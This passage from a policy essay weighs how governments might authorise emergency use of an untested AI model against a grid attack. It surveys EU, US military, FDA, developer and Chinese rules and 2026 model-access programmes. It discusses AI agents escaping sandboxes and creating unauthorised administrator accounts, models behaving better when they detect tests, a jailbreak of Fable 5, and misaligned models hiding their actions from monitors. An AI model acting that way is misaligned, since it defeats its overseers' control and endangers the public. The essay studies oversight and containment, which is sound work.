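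The same regulation delayed the high-risk duties until December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not change or delay Article 46, so the article is in force, but it has little effect until the duties it relaxes begin to apply. If the attack came before December 2027, officials would not need Article 46 to deploy the model, though the Act's separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models would still apply.

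The amendments also gave the EU's AI Office exclusive responsibility for supervising many systems whose developer also built the underlying model. Systems for critical infrastructure stay with national regulators, so grid operators would know to ask their national regulator. The EU has not said whether the AI Office can issue an Article 46 authorisation for the systems it supervises. If a national regulator suspects that one of those systems breaks the rules, the office has up to four months to say whether it will act. Officials should settle both points before a crisis.

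### The Pentagon's waiver

The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before military units receive them. The reviewers consider, among other things, whether commanders can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force and whether the weapon has worked in realistic tests. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the legal review.

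This arrangement is fast, makes it clear who made the decision, and keeps one check mandatory even in an emergency. The grid's operators could likewise choose a few short checks that no official may waive, such as testing from inside the sandbox that the live network can't be reached. There is no good reason to skip a check that takes an hour if its failure would make every other safeguard useless.

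The waiver is a poor template in other respects. The person who grants it belongs to the organisation that wants the weapon, and the directive sets no expiry date for the waiver and no deadline for completing the review afterwards. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so it would not govern a military team that used the new model to repair the grid. That team might be able to deploy the model without the review or the waiver.

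### Emergency authorisation of medicines

US law has a more developed exception for drugs, vaccines and other medical products. The health secretary first declares that the circumstances justify emergency use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can then authorise an unapproved product, or a new use of an approved one, if it finds that

- the product may be effective against a serious or life-threatening condition,
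- its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and
- there is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

"May be effective" is a much weaker standard than the substantial evidence that ordinary drug approval requires. But the FDA still has to consider alternatives, as officials do under the decision rule. It can also attach conditions. Doctors usually have to report serious side effects, and patients must be told, where practicable, that they can refuse the product. The authorisation lasts until the declaration ends or the FDA revokes it.

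Hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, shows how withdrawal can work. On March 28, 2020, the FDA authorised it and a related drug, chloroquine, for some hospital patients with COVID-19. The evidence was mainly laboratory results and limited reports from patients. The authorisation covered only supplies from the national stockpile and patients who could not take part in a clinical trial. BARDA, a federal agency that supports the development of emergency medicines, had requested it. Rick Bright, BARDA's director at the time, later alleged in a whistleblower complaint that political appointees had pressed for wide access to the drugs.

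On April 24 the FDA warned about dangerous heart rhythm problems. In early June, RECOVERY, a large randomised British trial, reported that 25.7% of patients given hydroxychloroquine had died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of those given usual care. The difference could have been due to chance, but the trial showed no sign of a benefit. On June 15, 79 days after issuing the authorisation, the FDA revoked it at BARDA's request. The FDA had concluded that the drugs were unlikely to be effective against COVID-19 and that their benefits no longer outweighed their risks.

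Officials ended the exception because evidence kept arriving after they made it. RECOVERY didn't depend on the American authorisation, and it enrolled enough patients to settle a question that thousands of hurried prescriptions had left open. An emergency deployment needs similar independent testing. The grid model's remaining safety tests should continue on other computers while it works, run by testers who don't report to the people running the repairs. If the tests stop because the model is already in use, officials deciding whether to renew the authorisation will have learned little except that nothing has visibly gone wrong.

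### Why a drug is an imperfect model

A month of good results from the grid model is weaker evidence than a month of good results from a drug. Researchers can give the same tablets to thousands of people and treat the results as largely separate observations, but a thousand copies of the model may all share one flaw. The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which a drug can't do.

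Harm from an AI model is also harder to confine than harm from a drug. A drug mostly affects the person who takes it, and a patient can refuse it. Residents of a city can't opt out of the software that controls their electricity, and one bad command could affect all of them at once. A manufacturer also can't quietly change a drug's active ingredient, but developers often update their models, and an authorisation based on the old version may be worthless if the new one behaves differently.

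Withdrawing a model also differs from withdrawing a drug, because a model can leave behind patches, passwords and accounts that stay active after it stops. The agents in the Hugging Face attack, for example, created administrator accounts in OpenAI's systems. Once the FDA revokes a drug's authorisation, hospitals can stop giving it to new patients, though US law lets patients who have already started continue if their doctor thinks it necessary. Hydroxychloroquine also remained on sale for malaria and lupus, so doctors could still prescribe it for COVID-19. But leftover tablets have no effect unless someone takes them.

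Software is easier to control in one respect. An official has to act to end a drug authorisation early, but engineers can set a model's credentials to expire automatically, so the deployment would end unless someone deliberately renewed it.

### Emergency clauses in developers' policies

A developer's own rules could block an emergency deployment even if the law allows it. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, included an emergency exception in a footnote. It was meant for a situation in which a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. Anthropic could then substantially loosen its restrictions, but it promised to do so only in consultation with governments and to make its case publicly as far as possible.

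This exception was narrow. An ordinary attack on a power grid would not have qualified, however many people it endangered. The exception also had no expiry date or standard of evidence, and Anthropic would still have made the decision.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, has no such clause, but the company wouldn't necessarily find it harder to loosen its safeguards in a crisis. The 2023 policy needed an exception because it made firm commitments. The current one lets the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a model's benefits justify its risks. If their case depends heavily on other developers' models already posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve it.

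Anthropic also promises to keep its safeguards as described or to report notable departures, generally in its next risk report. These reports appear every three to six months. It says it should try hard to prevent lasting changes, as opposed to temporary ones, from significantly increasing risk. These terms could allow an emergency deployment, but the public might not learn of it until long after the attack. The grid's government should require notice of any weakened safeguard before the model starts work, rather than rely on that report.

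An earlier version, Anthropic (2024), dealt more directly with trusted users. It allowed them to use a model with reduced safeguards if other controls gave equivalent assurance. These controls could include vetting users, restricting access, monitoring, keeping logs and planning for incidents. Most of them would also be useful on the grid, but they were meant to prevent misuse.

Other exceptions in developers' policies concern competition. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it publicly acknowledges the change and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A developer could invoke this kind of exception without a crisis, and it offers little guidance to an official facing one.

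### China's emergency framework

China's framework is mainly for emergencies that AI causes. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the country's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued non-binding guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI services. The guidelines define four levels of severity and recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

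Zhang and colleagues propose building on this framework. Developers would commit in advance to applying particular safeguards once a model reached a dangerous level of capability. In the response phase, they would suspend or restrict access to a critically dangerous model and report the incident. Afterwards they would investigate without assigning blame and run exercises based on the incident. These are suggestions, not Chinese law, and none of them gives officials a way to use a model that hasn't passed its checks.

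China requires security assessments for some generative AI services before their release. But the measures that impose them, in force since 2023, exempt organisations that don't offer the service to the public. A Chinese grid company using a model internally could therefore have no AI-specific check to waive, much like a European one before December 2027.

The severity levels could still be useful in an authorisation. Article 46 leaves a regulator to decide during the crisis what counts as an exceptional reason. A government could instead decide beforehand that, for example, only an attack in the top two levels would allow anyone to request an untrusted model.

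### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who decides | What they must find | How long it lasts | After refusal or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 46, ordinary route | National regulator | Exceptional reasons, and a system that meets the Act's requirements | A limited period during the assessment | No use before the assessment is complete |
| Article 46, urgent route | Police or civil protection authority, then the regulator | Urgent public security reasons or an imminent threat to people | Until the regulator decides | Stop at once and discard outputs |
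| Directive 3000.09 waiver | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Urgent military need | No limit stated | Senior review still required |
| US emergency authorisation of medicines | FDA, after the health secretary's declaration | Possible effectiveness, benefits above risks, no adequate alternative | Until the declaration ends or the FDA revokes it | Existing patients may continue |
| Anthropic's 2023 clause | Anthropic, in consultation with governments | A reckless actor and an imminent global catastrophe | No limit stated | No procedure stated |

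China's framework is not in the table because it has no comparable exception. The rules that do have one mostly assume that officials can learn what a product does by watching it. An untrusted model might hide what it is doing, so an authorisation for one has to work even if the reports from the deployment are wrong.

### Do temporary exceptions end?

Critics of emergency powers argue that temporary exceptions tend to become permanent, and there is good evidence that they can. The United States declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. When the American public health emergency for COVID-19 ended in May 2023, the separate declaration that supported emergency authorisations stayed in force. This was practical, because people were still using the authorised products, but such reliance also makes an exception hard to end.

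The same thing could easily happen on the grid. After three weeks the new model would be better at using the control software than some of the engineers, and the operators might have sent the outside specialists home. Its record would look good. The operators would know that removing it would slow repairs the next day, but they still couldn't see the risk of keeping it.

Safety standards can also weaken gradually without anyone declaring an emergency. Zhang and colleagues report that when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, METR's policy director worried that risk could now increase in small steps with no clear limit. A series of short renewals of an emergency exemption could also let risk increase this way if officials compare each renewal only with the last.

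A longer deployment can turn a sensible decision into a bad one even if the model never changes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each week of use carries a 0.5% chance of an undetected harmful attempt, which would do $20 billion of damage. Over three weeks the chance is about 1.5%, and the expected damage is about $300 million. If the model saves $800 million in that time, the deployment is worthwhile. But if the attack then ends and the model stays in use, the expected damage keeps growing with no further savings to offset it. It exceeds $800 million in the ninth week and reaches about $4.6 billion after a year.

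One argument for these rules is that officials will make exceptions anyway. Some players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted AI defences quickly, and hospitals used Epic's deterioration index on COVID-19 patients before anyone had published research on it. People also adopt new AI tools hastily when there is no emergency. Zhang and colleagues describe how an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. Regulators then restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The national cyber response centre warned that it could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data.

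This reply is partly persuasive. An improvised deployment has no expiry date either, and probably no list of what the model has changed, so the critics' objection applies to it even more strongly. The hydroxychloroquine authorisation ended in less than three months partly because the FDA had written down the conditions that would justify it and could later find that they were no longer met.

But a formal exception creates risks that improvisation doesn't. Officials who know that a lawful route exists may use it for crises that a vetted model could handle, and developers may put less effort into finishing tests on time. The case for a rule therefore depends on its limits. A rule that lets the same officials renew a deployment indefinitely without new evidence could be worse than no rule, because it would make a reckless decision look responsible.

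### What an authorisation for an untrusted model would need

Article 46 covers specific systems, and the hydroxychloroquine authorisation covered specific patients. An authorisation for the grid model should be at least as narrow and should name the task. It could permit one version of the model to look for flaws in copied circuit-breaker software and write patches for the replica, with no more than five copies of the model running at a time. Using the model to identify the attackers, or using an updated version, would then need a separate decision. The official who signs the authorisation should also record why the vetted model can't do the job, even with more copies running.

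The authorisation should have an **expiry date**, and seven days would be a reasonable start for the grid. To renew it, officials would need new test results, a current estimate of the remaining benefit and a fresh look at the vetted alternatives. They should compare the deployment with the original conditions, not just with the previous week. The authorisation should end early if the attack ends, and should never run past a fixed maximum, such as six weeks. By then the tests should be complete, and the model should have to pass the normal release gate. Engineers should not be able to renew the model's credentials once the authorisation has lapsed.

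Someone independent of the operators, the developer and the minister who approved the model should be able to stop it without first proving that it has done harm. All three may be reluctant to stop it, because the operators want power restored, the developer wants its model to succeed, and the minister may want to be proved right. The independent official's role differs from that of the engineer who responds to alarms on each shift. The official would also see the results of the continuing tests, and could end the deployment because of a finding that had not yet caused a problem on the grid.

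Unnecessary stops would cost less than they seem to. If the model's $800 million benefit accrues evenly over three weeks, losing a day costs about $38 million. A one-day stop is therefore worth it if it has more than about a one in 500 chance of preventing the possible $20 billion in damage. The official should have to explain the stop within that day, so that the operators can answer the concern or make other plans, and the model should restart only under a new authorisation.

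**Records and reports.** The people deciding on renewal should also receive the logs that auditors need, along with the test results and reports of any incidents. A summary by the operators isn't enough, because they have an interest in continuing the deployment. Some reporting deadlines already exist for developers. Zhang and colleagues list two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, and 24 hours under California law for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An authorisation should require much faster notice to the independent official, who may be able to prevent the harm. After the emergency, the government should publish the decision and the reasons for it, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

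**A withdrawal plan.** In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) describe measures for a model that turns out to be dangerous after release, from limiting its users, features or requests to shutting it down completely. They recommend that developers decide in advance who can order each measure, write the right to take these measures into customers' contracts, and arrange fallbacks for customers who depend on the model.

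One of their scenarios shows how difficult this could be for a grid. A developer reduces the number of requests its model will accept, but exempts approved customers in safety-critical fields, such as emergency services and energy. The exemption makes sense there because the danger comes from other people's misuse. If the danger came from the model itself, the same exemption would keep it running where it could do the most damage. The grid's contract should therefore guarantee continued service except during a safety stop.

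O'Brien and colleagues also note that these measures work only while the developer controls access to the model. If the government runs the model on its own hardware, the authorisation has to name who will delete the copies and who will check that none remain.

The operators should keep a list of every patch the model has written, where it is installed, what it replaced and who can write a substitute. They could rehearse the model's withdrawal during the first week by replacing one of its patches with an engineer's and timing it. If each replacement takes two days and the model is writing ten patches a day, they will soon be unable to manage without it. In that case, they should slow the model down until they can replace its patches about as fast as it writes them.

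## Limiting who may use a model: government access in 2026

An emergency authorisation limits what a model may do and for how long. Most decisions that governments and developers made about powerful models in 2026 were instead about who could use them. The two are easy to confuse, because a company that gives its model only to approved engineers seems to have the model under control.

### What vetting users can do

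A developer that checks its customers' identities makes misuse harder but learns nothing about what the model might do on its own. If a harmful attempt would come from the model's own aims, p in the decision rule is the same whether or not the engineer using the model has a security clearance.

Limiting who could use the models would probably not have prevented the incidents of summer 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were running the agents, and any sensible access list would have had all three near the top.

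Limiting access to a short list of users reduces the number of deployments, and so the chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each deployment has a 0.1% chance of an undetected harmful attempt, and these chances are independent. The chance of at least one such attempt is about 5% with 50 deployments and about 18% with 200. A developer can also make sandboxing a condition of access, but then the protection comes from the sandbox rather than the list, and the developer could require a sandbox of any customer.

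Vetting helps the grid's engineers mainly because it can lower c, the benefit lost to safeguards. A developer that knows its users can relax the kind of guardrails that hindered Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 products share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners.

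A filter that stops a criminal from getting the model to carry out an attack might also stop the model from doing so unprompted. Removing such filters for vetted users may therefore make the model more useful to them but also leave it less restrained.

### Project Glasswing

On April 7, Anthropic set up the best-known access programme of the year. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

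Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because the company did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to refine those safeguards on a less capable model first. It gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use.

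The partners were to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic expected them to examine code, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and simulate attacks. They agreed to share what they learned as far as they could. An independent summary of the model's safety documentation, also titled *Project Glasswing*, says the partners could use the model only for cybersecurity.

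On June 2, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, and that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer yet had adequate safeguards against misuse. The new group included power and water organisations, which had not been well represented in the first. A grid operator that wanted the model in April might therefore have waited eight weeks for it, much longer than the three weeks of testing that the operators in the grid example are trying to avoid.

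Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack on them could affect is sensible, but it means that a misaligned model would be working on the software where it could do the most damage. The partners that most need the model therefore also need the strictest controls on it.

The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, and Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching them. In the grid attack, the same bottleneck could limit B, the extra benefit of a stronger model. If engineers can check and install only 20 patches a day, a model that writes 100 a day helps no more than one that writes 20, unless its patches are better or it is better at choosing which flaws to fix first.

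Since October 6, Anthropic has offered access through a Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. Security teams apply for the tier that suits their work. Members of Project Glasswing move into a tier called Specialized Access.

### A senator's claim about classified systems

Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said on June 11 that General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command, had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, the model did this in an authorised test on government networks, and Warner was using it to argue for faster testing of models before release.

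The Economist's defence editor, Shashank Joshi, has confirmed that he quoted Warner accurately. The NSA has made no official statement, so the public evidence is a senator's account of a private briefing. SC Media's *Senate testimony alleges AI model breached NSA systems in hours* calls the claims unverified, but wrongly connects them to the jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) that led the government to restrict Anthropic's models the next day. That jailbreak made Fable 5 identify flaws in software and was unrelated to the alleged NSA breach.

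Without an official account, outsiders can't tell what access the model had at the start or what counted as breaking in. If the claim is even roughly right, the agency has a strong reason to use the model to find weaknesses in the agency's own systems, and an equally strong reason to keep the model in a sandbox during that work. A misaligned model with that ability could do enormous damage inside a classified network, however carefully the agency had chosen the model's operators.

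### OpenAI's wider access

OpenAI gave its models to many more defenders. Hackread's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber to Boost Defensive Cybersecurity Capabilities* reports that OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 and expanded in April to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that protect critical infrastructure. Gold's *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* reports that OpenAI also opened the programme to vetted government bodies, from federal agencies to local offices. These bodies get versions of its models with fewer guardrails.

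Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told Gold that OpenAI should not decide alone who gets its tools, and that everyone who needs cyber defence should have help, not only the largest companies. Anthropic argued for moving more slowly so that attackers would be less likely to get the same abilities. Both positions are mainly about misuse, and which is better depends on how soon attackers will have similar models anyway. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

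Misalignment is a separate reason for caution about wide access, because the offices that most need a model's help may also be the least able to supervise it. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, worry that state and local governments may be unable to defend themselves quickly as AI tools improve. Yet a local office is less likely than Microsoft to have people who can build a good sandbox and read the logs.

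In August, OpenAI replaced this arrangement with two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and introduced the model GPT-5.6-Cyber alongside them (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). OpenAI requires identity checks, continuous monitoring and a binding user agreement for both tiers. Many defenders had complained that leading models refused too many of their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

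Days earlier, OpenAI had delayed GPT-6 Astra because the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. CyberScoop reported that the company was slowing the model's development to build better guardrails, after agents' escapes from sandboxes had rattled policymakers. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refused advanced cyber requests.

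### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI's next specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on November 5 with restrictions on who could use it and what it would do. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, gives the usual reason for limiting users, which is that the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks if malicious people used it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that a few customers in the Daybreak Red tier received it first and OpenAI planned to extend it to all approved customers in that tier within weeks.

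The model is useful to defenders. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity. It also helped them write working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Of these flaws, 588 were previously unknown.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* emphasises that the company trained the model to stay within the scope researchers set. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that in a test called ExploitGym Honeypot, the model stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time without the safety instructions OpenAI normally adds, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI also monitors the model continuously for misalignment, restricts high-risk tools to approved network addresses, and applies extra oversight to work on critical infrastructure.

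These measures are much more relevant to an emergency deployment than an identity check. The test result would also be a large improvement, from about 55 violations in 1,000 trials to fewer than one. But if the grid's operators gave the model 1,000 independent tasks and the same rate held, there would still be about a 50% chance of at least one violation. The rate could be worse on the grid, since OpenAI measured it in its own test and a model may behave better when it detects a trap. The operators would still need a sandbox, but their engineers would have far fewer violations to deal with.

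### From a voluntary review to a shutdown

In May 2026, Ball and Frazier argued that the president probably couldn't force developers to submit models for vetting, and proposed a voluntary test period of two or three weeks before release. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the order requires a group led by the NSA to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing.

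Thirty days would cover all of the grid model's remaining tests. When the attack began, officials might already have the model in a government laboratory because the developer had given them access to evaluate it. They would be under great pressure to use it against the attack. The government has kept the framework secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it forbids such use. It should, because permission to test a model is not evidence that the model is safe to use.

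Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9 and received an export control directive three days later. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, from both models. Some reports described this as limiting the models to US citizens. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

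The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models and found that even much weaker ones could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the directive withdrew two models over an ability that was available elsewhere.

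*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" on June 26. Anthropic described the partners as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day, ending a 19-day suspension. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

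OpenAI avoided a similar order by cooperating early. At the government's request, it limited GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank, a frequent critic of the president, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that no law authorizes, but concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent legal process.

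The dispute is largely about procedure, which would matter to a grid operator seeking access during an attack. De Mooy reports that about 100 organisations had approved access by August, but that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. An operator outside that group would not know what to submit, whom to ask or how long an answer might take.

### Losing the model halfway through the work

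The Pentagon cut off Anthropic in February after a dispute over limits on military use, then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *NSA Taps Anthropic AI Amid War Dept Risk Warning* (Katz, 2026) relays an Axios report in which unnamed sources said that the NSA, which the Pentagon oversees, was nonetheless using Anthropic's Mythos Preview by April.

By June 23, parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5. The exact cause is unclear. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) connects the loss to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but the same story also ran under the headline *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool*, which Russia Herald reposted from the Russian state broadcaster RT, cites a New York Times report that the loss followed the export restrictions and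 that the NSA was using the model to find software weaknesses at the time.

If that account is right, one part of the government took away a tool that another part was using for defence. Nothing in these reports suggests that the model had misbehaved at the NSA or that the agency's staff had misused it. An agreement between the grid's operators and the developer would not prevent a similar loss of access, because the developer has to obey a government order whatever it has promised its customers.

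In the grid example, the model provides $800 million in benefits over three weeks, so a 19-day shutdown starting on the third day would lose about $724 million of that. The risk from the model would also fall while it was off. But the operators would already have spent two days building a sandbox and moving engineers from their own repairs to checking the model's patches, and they would have to reverse all of that while the attack spread.

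Defenders can limit the loss by keeping the vetted model in use throughout and arranging access to a second developer's model. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Anthropic's Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. On June 22, while Anthropic's newest models were still shut off, OpenAI released a more capable version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). A defender already approved by both companies could have kept working.

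The operators should also give the developer a list of everyone who will use the model, with proof of nationality. A developer could check a dozen engineers in an evening, but not hundreds of millions of customers. With that list, engineers who were still allowed to use the model after an order like the June directive might be able to continue.

Running the model on the government's own computers would prevent a sudden withdrawal, but the developer could no longer stop the model if it turned out to be dangerous. It would be better to agree in advance which findings should end access for which users. A discovery that strangers can get past the public version's safeguards is a poor reason to cut off a few known engineers working in a sandbox. But if the model has attacked another organisation unprompted, even the most trusted users should lose access at once.

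### How far these cases are precedents

None of these programmes was an emergency deployment of an untested model. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the US government, AISI and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to bypass its safeguards. Mythos Preview had also been safety-tested, although it had been used outside Anthropic for only a few weeks when Project Glasswing began. Mythos Preview was therefore better understood than the grid model but still lacked the record of use that a vetted model needs.

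There was also no declared emergency. The White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced a programme on November 26 to modernise federal systems. On December 2, the government urged companies to strengthen theirs, but said that advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026). No government is publicly known to have deployed an untested model under a declared emergency, though one could have done so without public knowledge, particularly in an intelligence agency.

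The programmes are more useful as administrative precedents. They show that a developer can give a powerful model to selected infrastructure companies before the public gets it, and that governments and developers can negotiate a partial restoration of access in two weeks. They provide little evidence about whether those companies could contain a misaligned model. A lack of reported attacks by the model would be weak reassurance, because neither of the two victims that Anthropic contacted about its own test incidents had noticed the break-in.

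A grid operator could still use a place in one of these programmes to prepare for an attack. It could run each new model on copies of its control software, record every flaw the model finds and every attempt to go beyond the task, and plant a few passwords the model isn't authorised to use to see whether it uses them. After several months, the operator would have a record of how that model behaved on its systems, and might not need an untrusted one when an attack began.
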